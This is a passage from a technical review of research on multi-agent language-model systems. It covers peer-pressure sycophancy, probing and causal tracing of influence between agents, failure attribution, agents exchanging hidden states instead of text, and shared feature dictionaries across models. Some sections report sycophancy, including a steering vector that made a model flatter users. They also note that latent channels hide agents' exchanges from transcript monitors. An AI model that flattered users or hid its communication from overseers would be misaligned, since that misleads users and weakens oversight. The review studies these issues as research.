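Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that this behaviour comes from pretraining and that later training partly reduces it. A more common explanation is that models learn to please people during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers people like. The study compared base models, trained only to predict text, with the finished chat models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families. On questions that both versions could answer correctly, the base model gave in at least as often as the chat model in 10 of 12 comparisons. The largest difference they highlight is for Qwen when the opinions appeared in the model's own turns. The base model gave in on 92% of questions and the chat model on 38%.

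The comparison shows that models can have this weakness without preference training. It is weaker evidence about what preference training adds, because the chat models also went through supervised fine-tuning, and one stage could make models more compliant while the other makes them less so. A base model may also repeat the peers' answer for a different reason than a chat model does, because it continues text, and a passage in which three sources agree on an answer usually goes on to give that answer.

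### Influence in live debates

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that wrote their own opinions instead of reading prepared ones. Three copies of a model debated 2,400 questions. As a control, each copy also reconsidered its answer the same number of times without seeing the others' responses. When an agent had changed its answer, the researchers tested it again by making it answer immediately after reading its peers' responses, before it had written any reasoning.

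In 65% of these changes by Qwen3.5-9B, the immediate answer already matched the agent's later answer, compared with 22% in the control. The figures were 52% and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 49% and 13% for Gemma-4-E4B. So in many cases, reading had already settled the agent's answer before it wrote its reasons, which makes its transcript a poor guide to what persuaded it.

Batra and colleagues also edited the messages. For Qwen, a peer's bare answer multiplied the odds that the agent would adopt that answer over its own by 1.8, and the peer's reasoning without its final answer multiplied them by 3.7. This seems to conflict with Kumarappan and Mujoo's finding that a lone dissenter that only stated the right answer gave 80% to 90% as much protection as one that argued for it. But Batra and colleagues removed only the line with the final answer, and the remaining reasoning may have revealed it.

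Labelling a peer's text as the agent's own earlier response, without changing its words, multiplied the odds in that text's favour by 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model. Moving the text elsewhere in the prompt had almost no effect. This fits the finding that opinions have a stronger effect when they are placed in the model's own turns.

To trace the influence inside the agent, the researchers blocked all its attention to the disagreeing peers' messages. This removed 80% of the influence in Qwen, 132% in Llama and 117% in Gemma, where 100% means that blocking had as much effect as replacing the messages with neutral filler. Values above 100% suggest that blocking disrupts more than the messages' influence. Qwen probably fell short of 100% because 24 of its 32 layers carry context forward in a running summary, which blocking attention can't interrupt. Studying only attention would miss part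 of the influence in such a model.

### Reading one agent for the state of another

An agent's activations depend only on its weights and what it has read. If its partner has a secret goal G, the activations h can't carry more information about G than the agent's context c does:

I(G; h) ≤ I(G; c)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Two partners with different goals who send the same words in the same context are indistinguishable to the agent reading them, and to any probe on that agent. A probe for a partner's state may therefore detect an inference the agent has drawn from the context, or only the words themselves.

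Early work looked for the beliefs of characters in a story or video inside a single model. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) trained probes on the attention heads of Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B to recover what a character in a story believed and what an all-knowing observer would believe. The probes did better on the observer's belief. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) used a similar method on a model that takes video as input, and found many attention heads from which a probe could recover the belief of a character in a simple grid world. In both studies, the evidence for the belief came from the story or video, and no second model was involved.

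In one test from the debates of Batra and colleagues, the prompt described the peer as either a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public. A linear probe on the reading agent's activations recovered this label with an AUROC of 0.85, which requires no inference about the peer because the label was in the prompt. The label also had little effect on whether the agent adopted the peer's answer. In Qwen, the professor label multiplied the odds of adoption by about 1.1, compared with 1.75 for changing a poor track record to a strong one.

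A partner's next move or hidden strategy is a better target for a probe, provided that it isn't in the prompt. Tirapongprasert and colleagues built a useful control for their probe of an agent's own intention in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They trained a classifier only on facts stated in the prompt, including the opponent's current and previous moves and how often each player had betrayed the other. Probing for the opponent's current move would have been trivial because it was already in the prompt.

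Sobotka and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing facts hidden from the player. Their comparison with a predictor trained on the raw prompt facts is the best evidence here that a model infers something about its opponent, but it shows only that the inference goes beyond what a linear predictor can do.

Beliefs can also change while an agent reasons. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) splits a model's reasoning into sentences and asks the model after each one what it believes and what it will do. The paper also decodes the model's activations and reports that ideas such as fear of exploitation or punishment are present in early and middle layers even when they don't appear in the written reasoning. But any game about cooperation and betrayal evokes such ideas, so their presence need not mean that the model attributes any intention to its opponent.

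A stricter test would vary the words and the partner's goal separately. For example, a researcher could train a probe on partners who reveal their goal in conversation and test it on partners who reveal it only through their moves. If the probe still worked, it would probably be detecting the goal the agent had inferred.

### Separating the sender from the message

These agents influence each other only through text, so a researcher can't follow an activation from sender to receiver. Instead, the researcher can either change the sender's activations, let it write a new message and rerun the receiver, or edit the message directly.

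Suppose agent A reads a supplier's records and reports to agent B, which decides whether to order. A warns about late deliveries in 90% of its reports. B orders with a probability of 0.2 after a report with the warning and 0.8 after one without it, so its overall chance of ordering is

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26

A researcher now steers A so that only 30% of its reports contain the warning. B's chance of ordering becomes

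0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62

Steering A's activations raised B's chance of ordering by 0.36. Deleting the warning from A's report, without changing A, raised it by 0.60. The first figure measures the effect of A's internal state on B, and the second measures the effect of the warning. Steering reduced the share of reports containing the warning by 60 percentage points, and multiplying that 0.60 by the warning's effect of 0.60 gives 0.36.

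This multiplication works only if steering changes nothing else that B responds to. If it also makes A sound more confident, B may order more often for that reason. The researcher can check by pasting the warning back into the steered reports. If B's chance of ordering returns to 0.2, the warning explains the whole effect.

A third intervention, inside B, deletes the warning but restores some of B's activations from the run with the warning. If B's chance of ordering then falls from 0.8 to 0.3, restoring those activations reproduces 83% of the warning's effect (a drop of 0.5 out of 0.6).

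Meng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers*, combined the second and third interventions. They removed a message or shuffled its words, then replaced the receiver's activations at fixed tokens after the message with those recorded when the message was intact. On a set of questions that require several facts, this reproduced over 96% of the answer changes the messages had caused in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. Activation changes from a different message reproduced 41% and 55% of the changes, so part of the match isn't specific to the message. A close match is also less informative in later layers, where the last token's activation nearly determines the answer.

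Interventions are needed because the same passive recordings can fit opposite explanations. *Active Neural Matter* (Chen and Yu, 2026) gives a small mathematical example. A source u sets an internal state z = u, and the output is either O = 2z or O = 2u. Both systems have the same state and output for every input; if u is 3, the state is 3 and the output is 6. But if an experimenter holds u at 3 and sets z to 5, the output is 10 in the first system and 6 in the second. Similarly, if A and B both read the supplier's records, A's activations may predict B's decision perfectly even if B ignores A's report.

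### Which agent caused the failure?

When a group of agents fails at a task, developers need to find out which agent caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a decisive error as an action whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If there are several, the earliest is treated as the cause. For the paper's dataset, Who&When, three experts marked the responsible agent and step in 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. When language models read the logs to identify them automatically, the highest accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

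The experts found the task difficult as well, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. Their definition depends on what would have happened after a correction, but they worked from the logs and didn't rerun the system. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 of the cases and considered the label uncertain in 14. GPT-5 found the labelled step in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones, so some of the low accuracy came from the labels. In one case, blame was hard to assign to one agent because an orchestrator told a web agent to click on a control that didn't exist, and the web agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem.

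DoVer therefore tests each suspicion. A language model proposes a faulty step and edits the orchestrator's plan or instruction at that point, and the system continues from there. Ma and colleagues repeated each run three times. The edits turned failure into success in 18% of runs on two sets of harder web and research tasks, 28% on an easier set and 49% on mathematics problems. On one of the harder sets, the tests supported 16% of the suspicions, refuted 21% and were inconclusive for 58%, often because the agents didn't carry out the edited instruction.

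*ReplayRCA* (2026) points out that an edit can fix a failed run without targeting the earliest cause of the failure. For example, a good instruction late in a run may make up for an early mistake. Agents also behave differently from run to run, so an edited run may succeed by luck. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) addresses this by resampling a step and measuring how the distribution of outcomes changes.

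Wang (2026), in *AgentTrace*, reports much higher accuracy without rerunning anything or using a language model. AgentTrace graphs which actions fed into which others, traces back from the visible error and ranks the possible causes. It ranked the right step first in 94.9% of 550 synthetic failures, compared with 68.5% for GPT-4. But features describing a step's position reached 87.3% by themselves, and Wang had placed 60% of the errors in the second or third step. Early mistakes may well be common in practice, as Wang argues, but the score is little evidence of how accurate AgentTrace would be if errors were distributed differently.

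A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, gets its labels from interventions. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the benchmark's creators inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. This produced 12,326 failures with a known cause, although inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), which tests only on 1,750 multi-agent runs, describes attribution on the single-agent runs as nearly saturated, so the low scores from 2025 don't show how well current models handle simple cases.

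All of these methods work on messages and actions, so they can show that a message mattered, but not why one agent wrote it or why another accepted it. Activation patching could help answer both questions. In the case of the missing control, a probe could test whether the web agent's activations encoded its absence, and patching could test whether that information affected the agent's click. An agent that never noticed the problem needs a different repair from one that noticed and obeyed anyway. The second possibility is plausible because *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that agents that yield to a majority still represent their original premise.

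Benchmarks built by inserting errors already contain the matched runs that patching needs, because each failed run has a successful counterpart that is identical until the error. If the agents ran on open-weight models, a researcher could copy activations from the successful run into one agent at a time, let the group continue, and see which change lets it complete the task.

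## What passes between agents that exchange hidden states instead of text?

At each step in writing text, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary but outputs only one, so a text message leaves out most of what the sender computed. The survey *Beyond tokens* (2026) covers systems that avoid this loss by sending internal vectors instead of words. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), the sender passes on its last-layer activations, and a small trained adapter prepares them for the receiver's input. Other systems send the memory that a model's attention layers build up as it reads.

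### Handing over a cache

In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) built LatentMAS, a system whose agents exchange hidden states instead of text. Several later studies have analyzed it. In one version, four copies of the same model act as planner, critic, refiner and solver. Each receives the question and its role instructions as text, but only the solver writes text.

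At every layer, attention computes two vectors for each token, a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the earlier keys and adds up the values, giving more weight to closer matches. The model stores the keys and values in a cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them.

After reading its prompt, the planner takes its last-layer activation h and feeds it back in as if it were the next token:

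e = hW_a, with W_a ≈ W_out⁺W_in

W_in holds the vector that represents each token at the input, W_out holds the vector used to score each token at the output, and W_out⁺ is a pseudo-inverse, which undoes W_out as nearly as possible. The planner takes up to 80 of these latent steps, and each one adds keys and values to its cache. The critic then puts the planner's cache, from all layers, in front of its own. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) writes the memory that agent i passes on as

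M_i = M_{i−1} ⊕ M_{i,prompt} ⊕ M_{i,steps}

where ⊕ joins caches end to end. The solver therefore receives the keys and values of every earlier prompt as well as every earlier latent step.

Agents with the same weights can exchange keys and values without translation, because the critic would compute the same ones at every layer from the planner's input. Zou and colleagues therefore call the transfer lossless, but the critic's ordinary training didn't prepare it to read activations in place of words.

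They also estimate how much information one vector could hold. If an activation with d entries combines d independent features, each absent, positive or negative, it can take 3ᵈ values. Since n tokens from a vocabulary of size V can form Vⁿ texts, matching the capacity of one activation takes d log 3 / log V tokens, or about 236 for Qwen3-4B. This is an estimate of capacity only, and it assumes that the model uses every combination.

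On nine benchmarks, LatentMAS was on average 14.6% more accurate than a single model and 2.8% more accurate than the same four agents communicating in text. It produced 70.8% fewer output tokens than the text version and ran about four times as fast. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B scored 81.1% alone, 92.3% with text and 93.8% with caches.

In *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026), agents holding different pieces of evidence answered 34% of 65 questions correctly when they exchanged caches and 23% when they exchanged text, a difference of seven questions. But caches are much larger than text messages, averaging 279 megabytes in this study. Agents built on different models would also need a learned link between them, according to *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

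### Does the message itself help?

Comparing LatentMAS with a single model doesn't isolate the effect of the latent steps, because the solver also receives the other agents' prompts. *LatentLens* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the latent steps from that of the prompts on seven of the nine benchmarks, with 20 latent steps per agent. The table gives average accuracy.

| What the solver receives from the other agents | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
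|---|---|---|
| Nothing (single model) | 77.1% | 79.1% |
| Their prompts | 79.2% | 81.6% |
| Prompts and latent steps (LatentMAS) | 72.9% | 64.2% |
| The same, without W_a | 73.7% | 81.5% |
| Prompts and vectors of zeros | 78.9% | 82.6% |
| Prompts and random vectors | 43.2% | 81.4% |
| Prompts and written messages | 80.6% | 83.0% |

The prompts raised accuracy by about two points, but the latent steps lowered it by more. In both models, vectors of zeros worked better than the real ones. Most of the loss came from two programming benchmarks, where LatentMAS produced many more answers that were not valid code.

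The larger loss in Qwen3-8B seems to come from W_a. Qwen3-4B uses the same matrix for input and output, so W_a changes almost nothing. Qwen3-8B has two separate matrices, and W_a maps one onto the other with a relative error of 0.92, where a matrix of zeros would have an error of 1. The solver did better with noise than with vectors converted this way. Qwen3-4B's accuracy instead fell gradually as latent steps were added, from 79.5% with one step to 64.3% with 80.

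These results are hard to reconcile with the original results. Zou and colleagues found that W_a improved accuracy and that 40 to 80 steps worked best, though with Qwen3-14B. On one programming benchmark, they report 80.5% for LatentMAS with Qwen3-8B, while Yang and colleagues got 29.9%. Zou and colleagues tuned their settings and averaged three runs, whereas the replication used one run and a fixed number of steps. The original study's single-model baseline was also weaker. On medical questions, Qwen3-8B alone scored 53.0% in the original study and 75.3% in the replication, the same score LatentMAS got in the original.

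*On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS* reports separate tests that support the sceptical reading for mathematics and science, where LatentMAS did at least as well with the transfer removed. On code, LatentMAS beat a single model, but text agents did much better than both.

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested whether a message's content matters by replacing the message with one the sender had produced for a different question. This separates the effect of receiving any message from the additional effect of the right content. On competition mathematics, the right messages raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 15.0 points, while messages about the wrong problem raised it by 8.3. On GSM8K, receiving any message lowered accuracy by 6.2 points and the right content raised it by 5.2, for a total effect of −1.0 points. These estimates are rough because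 they come from 60 and 100 questions.

Even the gain from the right message may not come from the sender's reasoning. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) describes the cache as alternating between prompts and generated material, and in LatentMAS every prompt contains the question. Swapping the cache therefore gives the solver a different problem. To check whether a separate sender was needed, Zhang and Emu had the receiver produce a message for itself with the same amount of computation. On GSM8K with Qwen3-4B, this worked about as well as the sender's message. On competition mathematics with Qwen3-8B, the sender's message was better by 10 points (95% interval 2.5 to 20), so a second agent may sometimes help.

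LatentMAS involves no training, and trained channels may do better. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) reports causal evidence that agents use the content of the compact vectors they receive. Its agents run on diffusion models, which refine a whole passage repeatedly instead of writing one token at a time.

### What probes find in the channel

*What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines the hidden states of a four-agent system working on mathematics, multiple-choice science questions and code. Linear probes on these states identified the type of task and the source agent almost perfectly. Most of the representation space was effectively unused. Information about whether an answer was correct peaked in the middle layers, but was just as strong when a single agent worked alone. Apart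 from their roles, the agents' states contained largely the same information. The paper concludes that the channel's apparent richness comes from the underlying model, not from coordination between agents.

Near-perfect role decoding is weak evidence of specialisation when the roles are written in the prompts. LatentMAS prompts name each agent's role, such as planner or critic, and attention carries those words to every later position. The agents also receive caches of different lengths, so a probe might identify them by their place in the sequence. Task identity is just as easy to decode, because the prompts ask for a number, a letter or a Python function. In *HyLaT* (2026), a system that combines text with latent vectors, the latent vectors from five datasets also carry task-specific information, but the datasets presumably differ in wording too.

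Researchers could reword the role instructions to test whether a probe relies on particular phrases, as Mohsin and Rahman did with their collusion probes. To test whether an agent does its job, the probe would need a different target. For example, researchers could plant errors in some of the planner's plans and use a probe to test whether the critic's activations differ between faulty and sound plans.

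The correctness result rules out collaboration as the source of the signal, but the signal could still help the receiver by indicating how likely the sender is to be right. Testing this would mean changing the signal and checking whether the receiver's answer changes.

The estimate of 236 tokens per vector holds only if every direction carries a separate feature, so the unused space is evidence against it. Vectors confined to a few dozen directions can have an average cosine similarity near zero, so a low average doesn't show that vectors are spread over many directions. Zou and colleagues rely on this average to argue that latent vectors are more diverse than the vectors behind written text (for Qwen3-4B, 0.10 for latent vectors and 0.13 for text).

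In a harder test, Yang and colleagues used probes to identify the domain (physics, chemistry or biology) and then the subdomain of graduate-level science questions that all have the same format. The table shows F1 scores (out of 100) for Qwen3-8B, averaged over classes and over the three agents that send latent vectors.

| Target | First vector: latent | First vector: text agents | First 20 vectors: latent | First 20 vectors: text agents | No information |
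|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | 74 | 83 | 52 | 84 | 22 |
| Subdomain | 35 | 35 | 17 | 42 | 6 |

The paper concludes that detailed information fades as latent steps accumulate. But the information can't have disappeared, because the 20 vectors include the first one. The probe probably had more trouble finding it among 81,920 numbers per question, with only 198 questions. Probes on text agents had just as many numbers and didn't get worse, so the later latent vectors do seem to add little except noise.

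### Recovering shared and private causes

Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration*, try to work out what agents have in common and send each agent the relevant part. They assume that a set of hidden causes Z, which they call thoughts, produces the activations H of all the agents:

H = f(Z)

In their example, two agents choose how to get to an airport. Luggage matters only to the first, which picks a car, and punctuality only to the second, which picks a train. Speed matters to both. The researchers observe only H and want to recover the three causes and which agents each one affects.

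They train an autoencoder to compress H into estimated causes Ẑ and rebuild it with a function f̂, minimising

‖H − f̂(Ẑ)‖² + ‖J‖₁

Each entry of the matrix J is the change in one entry of H per unit change in one cause. This penalty limits how many entries of H each cause can affect, whereas an ordinary SAE limits how many features are active on a given text.

According to three theorems, such a model can recover the causes two agents share, the causes private to one of them, and which causes affect which agents, though it may list the causes in a different order. The theorems require f to be smooth and invertible, so that no two sets of causes produce the same activations. The effects of the causes must also vary enough between cases to reveal every dependence, and the learned model must match the distribution of H exactly, with as few dependencies as possible.

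The airport example shows how sparsity helps identify shared causes. Suppose luggage and speed affect every entry of the first agent's activations, and speed and punctuality affect every entry of the second's. A model that replaced "speed" with "speed plus luggage" would need all three causes to explain the second agent, so sparsity would rule it out. But a model that replaced "luggage" with "luggage plus speed" would still need only two causes per agent and would fit just as well, even though its private cause for the first agent would mix luggage with the shared cause, speed. The stated conditions don't seem to exclude this, so the theorem about private causes looks too strong, while the one about shared causes is unaffected.

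Such mixing need not happen in practice. On artificial data with known causes, the autoencoder recovered both the shared and private causes, while a version without the penalty mixed them. In eight larger tests with up to 1,024 causes, the autoencoder with the penalty also recovered most of them.

To use the method with language models, Zheng and colleagues take each agent's activation at the last token of its response. Each agent receives the estimated causes that affect it, weighted by how many agents share them, and a trained adapter turns these into a vector placed before its next input. The agents still send their ordinary messages to everyone. In tests with five models, three agents debated mathematics problems for two rounds. The method beat a system of fine-tuned agents in nine of ten comparisons, losing only with Llama 3 8B on GSM8K (68.4% against 69.2%). On the MATH benchmark, Qwen3-1.7B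 scored 93.0% with the method, compared with 75.8% for the fine-tuned agents and 43.6% for one model alone.

Higher accuracy doesn't show that the autoencoder found the right causes, because nobody knows the true causes in a language model. A trained vector at the start of the input might raise accuracy regardless of what it contains. Zhang and Emu's test, in which the agents receive vectors from a different question, would help show whether the content matters.

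Real agents may also fail to meet the theorems' conditions. Copies of one model that read the same question and the same messages may have few private causes, and if every cause affects every entry, sparsity can't separate the causes. Superposition can prevent invertibility, because activations with fewer entries than causes generally can't determine all the causes. Matching the distribution of H exactly would take unlimited data, but the researchers trained on 500 questions, and the joined activations of three Llama 3 8B agents have 12,288 entries. Even a perfectly recovered cause has no label, so someone would still have to work out that it represents speed, for example.

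### Direct access, but nothing to read

Influence between agents is easier to trace through latent channels than through text. When the message is a set of vectors, a researcher can record it exactly, probe it, or replace part of it while keeping the receiver's own prompt fixed, as Zhang and Emu did.

People can't read a cache to see whether the critic objected to the plan, and monitors that read transcripts have only the solver's answer. Zou and colleagues offer a "debug mode", in which each agent also writes text from the same context, without sending it on. They checked 100 cases by hand. The text was correct in 77 of the 80 cases where the final answer was right, and contained errors in 18 of the 20 where it was wrong. They take this as evidence that the text is a reliable guide to the vectors. But the two could also agree because the same model will often fail on a hard question whether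 it works in text or in vectors. A useful comparison would be text from an agent that had not received the others' latent steps.

Some systems keep part of the exchange readable. *Augmenting Multi-Agent Communication with State Delta Trajectory* (2025) describes agents that send ordinary text along with the change in the model's hidden state after each token. The text in such a system may not reflect what the vectors contribute. In *HyLaT*, the latent vectors that agents produced in the second round attended mainly to the other agent's latent vectors from the first. This pattern suggests that some of the exchange bypassed the text, although attention doesn't prove influence.

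## Can agents built on different models share one feature dictionary?

A researcher could use an SAE to count how many agents in a group have a "promise" feature active, or to compare a buyer agent's features with a seller agent's after the same offer. Separate SAEs don't allow this if the agents run on different models, because training numbers each SAE's features arbitrarily. Feature 512 in an SAE trained on Llama is unrelated to feature 512 in one trained on Qwen.

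The two models' dictionaries may contain different features, so renumbering the features would not be enough to make the dictionaries match. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), even two SAEs for the same model differ in most of their features if their training starts from different random values. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) note that only a minority of features can be paired after training by checking whether they are active on the same text.

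Agents with the same weights can already share one SAE if its training text resembled what they read and write. Aghzal and colleagues doubted that this was true for their web agent.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is an SAE trained on several models at once. When models A and B read the same text, it computes

f = TopK(ReLU(E_A h_A + E_B h_B + b)),  ĥ_A = D_A f + b_A,  ĥ_B = D_B f + b_B

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The two models share one list of feature strengths, f, but each has its own decoder. Each feature's direction in model A, d_A, is a column of D_A, and its direction in model B, d_B, is the matching column of D_B. Training minimizes the error in both reconstructions, ĥ_A and ĥ_B. Because the models may split text into tokens differently, researchers pair activations only at points where both models have just finished the same stretch of text.

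Suppose A's activations have two entries and B's have three, and both models read a sentence that contains a promise. Their activations are h_A = (2, 0) and h_B = (0, 0, 4). The encoders add half of A's first entry to a quarter of B's third, so the promise feature has a strength of 1 + 1 = 2. The decoders multiply this strength by d_A = (1, 0) and d_B = (0, 0, 2), which gives (2, 0) and (0, 0, 4). One feature therefore reproduces both activations exactly, although they have different numbers of entries. But if only A's activation is available, the strength falls to 1 and the copy of h_A is (1, 0), half of what it should be.

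To see whether a feature belongs to one model or both, researchers compare the lengths of its two directions:

R = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

A value near 1 suggests that only A has the feature, a value near 0 that only B has it, and 0.5 that they share it equally. In the example R is 0.33, but only because B's activations are larger overall. Scaling both models' activations to the same size before training would bring R to 0.5.

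In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) were the first to use crosscoders to compare models with different architectures. They trained a crosscoder with 131,072 features on 100 million pairs of activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and it explained about 82% of the variance.

They then used the dictionary to move steering vectors from Llama to Qwen. They found the shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to the vector, then averaged those features' Qwen directions, weighted by similarity. If two features had cosine similarities of 0.4 and 0.2 with the vector, for example, the translation would be two thirds of the first feature's Qwen direction plus one third of the second's. A translated sycophancy vector made Qwen flatter users much as the original did with Llama. The vector's highest similarity to any dictionary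 feature was 0.38, so it was not simply one of those features. The evidence is mainly example replies, but it suggests an operator could steer a mixed group without finding a new vector for each model.

### One dictionary with an encoder for each model

A crosscoder's need for all the models at once is a serious drawback for studying agents, because each agent reads its own context and the other models have no matching activation. Ognev and colleagues designed SharedSAE to avoid this. Each model m has its own encoder and decoder, and the models choose the active features by a joint vote:

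a_m = ReLU(E_m(h_m − b_m) + c_m)

I = the k features with the largest totals in Σ a_m / ‖a_m‖

ĥ_m = D_m(a_m, with features outside I set to zero) + b_m

Dividing by ‖a_m‖ gives every model equal weight in selecting features. Suppose k is 1 and there are three features, with strengths of (8, 6, 0) in model A and (0, 0.6, 0.8) in model B. Adding these directly gives (8, 6.6, 0.8), which selects A's strongest feature and is barely affected by B. Dividing by the lengths, 10 and 1, gives (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), which add up to (0.8, 1.2, 0.8). This selects the second feature, which both models use. Each model keeps its own strength for that feature, 6 in A and 0.6 in B.

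In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model alone determines which features are used, to prepare the dictionary for use with a single model. Each model's features must also reconstruct the other models' activations, so that a feature has to represent the same thing in every model.

Ognev and colleagues trained SharedSAE with k = 128 on four base models of about a billion parameters each. The table shows the share of variance in each model's activations that the dictionaries explain.

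| Model | Its own SAE | SharedSAE, used alone | Crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 83.8% | 80.4% | 67.9% |
| Llama-3.2 | 80.7% | 79.4% | 69.0% |
| OLMo-2 | 81.2% | 79.5% | 69.3% |
| Gemma-3 | 86.8% | 82.1% | 23.3% |

Sharing a dictionary distorts the models' predictions more than it first appears to. Replacing Qwen3's activations with SharedSAE's reconstructions moved its predictions about two thirds further from normal than using reconstructions from Qwen3's own SAE (a divergence of 0.309 instead of 0.186). The difference was much smaller for OLMo-2.

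When the four models read the same text and each independently chose 128 features, all four agreed on about 59. A typical feature's strength had a correlation of 0.785 between models, 1.8 times as high as for separate SAEs matched afterwards. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that training rewards both kinds of agreement, so descriptions of what the features mean are a more independent test. Descriptions that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for identifying a feature in at least one model averaged 0.85 across all four. Only 17% of the features had such a description, although the models' own SAEs did no better on a similar measure.

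The features' effects on behaviour match less well between models. In examples, steering with one feature at the same strength moved all four models towards the same concept, but features that detect single tokens never steered any of them. Scores for a feature's effect on the output correlated at only 0.48 between models. So if the same feature is active in two agents, they have probably read something similar, but they may not act on it in the same way.

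Researchers can add a new model later by freezing the dictionary and training only an encoder and decoder for that model. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, added this way, did as well as it did with its own SAE. This matters because agents usually run on models trained to follow instructions, and the original four models were not. SharedSAE was trained on text from English educational web pages, and nobody has yet tried it on models of the size that most agent studies use.

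### One SAE in a common space

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, instead translate every model's activations into one common space and train a single ordinary SAE there. The translations into and out of this space are

z = Φ_in(A_m N_m(h_m)),  ĥ_n = N_n⁻¹(B_n Φ_out(z))

N_m standardises model m's activations and removes correlations between their entries. The matrices A_m and B_n are specific to models m and n, while all the models share the small networks Φ_in and Φ_out. Training encourages accurate reconstruction of activations within and between models. It also makes different models' vectors for the same text more similar and vectors for different texts less similar.

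Kim and colleagues trained the space and an SAE on data from four models, from the Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3 families. The SAE has 32,768 features, 32 of them active at a time. They later added OLMo-2-7B by training only that model's two matrices. They measured agreement between models by Jaccard overlap, the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in either. The overlap was 0.59 to 0.61 for pairs of the original models given the same text, and in the same range for pairs that included OLMo. An overlap of 0.6 means that two models share 24 of their 32 active features.

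The researchers compare this with a random overlap of about 0.001, apparently assuming that all features are active equally often. Common features will overlap even on unrelated texts, so the overlap between models reading different texts would be a better baseline.

They also checked 590 candidate features for shared meaning by comparing the texts that most strongly activate each one in different models. The median overlap was 0.57. One of the clearest features responded to "Pakistani" in Llama, "Swedish" in SmolLM2 and "Egyptian" in OLMo, so it seems to represent nationality rather than a particular word. The researchers chose their examples from features with high overlap, so most features probably match less closely across models.

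In one test of the common space, they translated an activation from the middle of one model, inserted it at the last token of another and let the second model finish the computation. The second model chose the same next token as it normally would in 72% to 88% of cases. This is weaker evidence than a steering test would be, which they did not run, because the second model had also read the text and kept its other activations.

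The shared SAE harms predictions more here than SharedSAE's results might suggest. When its reconstructions replaced OLMo's real activations, the model's typical probability for the correct next token fell by about a third, compared with 12% for OLMo's own SAE. Kim and colleagues report that the shared SAE retains 94% of the usefulness of OLMo's own SAE, but their scale sets zero at the model's performance with the activation deleted, which almost any reconstruction would beat. OLMo's vectors also have more dimensions than the common space, and mapping them into that space and back preserved only 73% of their variance, compared with 59% for Qwen3-14B.

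The researchers screened models before training and kept only those whose activations a simple linear map could match to Llama's. Five of the nine candidates failed, including Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B, so an operator can't assume that a mixed group will fit into one space. The map found the matching text at least 98% of the time for the models that passed and less than 5% of the time for those that failed. Gemma-3 also caused the crosscoder's worst result in the SharedSAE comparison.

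### Separating shared from private features

Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, let training decide which features are shared. They project each model's activation to a common length with a fixed random matrix P_i, encode it with one encoder for all the models, and split the result with a gate g:

z = TopK(ReLU(W P_i h_i + b))

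copy of P_i h_i = D_shared(g ⊙ z) + D_i((1 − g) ⊙ z)

The gate holds a number between 0 and 1 for each feature, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A feature with a strength of 2 and a gate of 0.9 contributes 1.8 through the shared dictionary and 0.2 through model i's private one. Training pushes the gates towards 0 or 1. It also rewards rebuilding activations from the shared dictionary alone, since the private dictionaries could otherwise do the rebuilding instead. The shared dictionary has one direction per feature for all models, whereas SharedSAE gives each model its own.

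Zhu and Luo tested this only on vision models. For photographs processed by ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2, the whole system had an R² of 0.60 and the shared part alone 0.54, compared with 0.71 for separate SAEs. To test whether the shared features had the same meaning across models, they used the shared part of one model's activation to search for the same image among another model's. This worked up to a hundred times better than searching with the private parts, but success rates were still low. They did not steer one model with features from another. Removing the ten most important shared features from an image's description changed a classifier's prediction in 52% to 74% of cases, so the features matter for recognition.

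In a mixed group, a private dictionary might reveal something that only the Qwen agents represent. But the gate is sensitive to a training setting that researchers have no principled way to choose, and nobody has tried the method on language models.

### Features that only seem specific to one model

Crosscoders can produce false differences between models. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) traced some of them to the penalty that early crosscoders used to limit the number of active features. This penalty was f(‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖) for each active feature.

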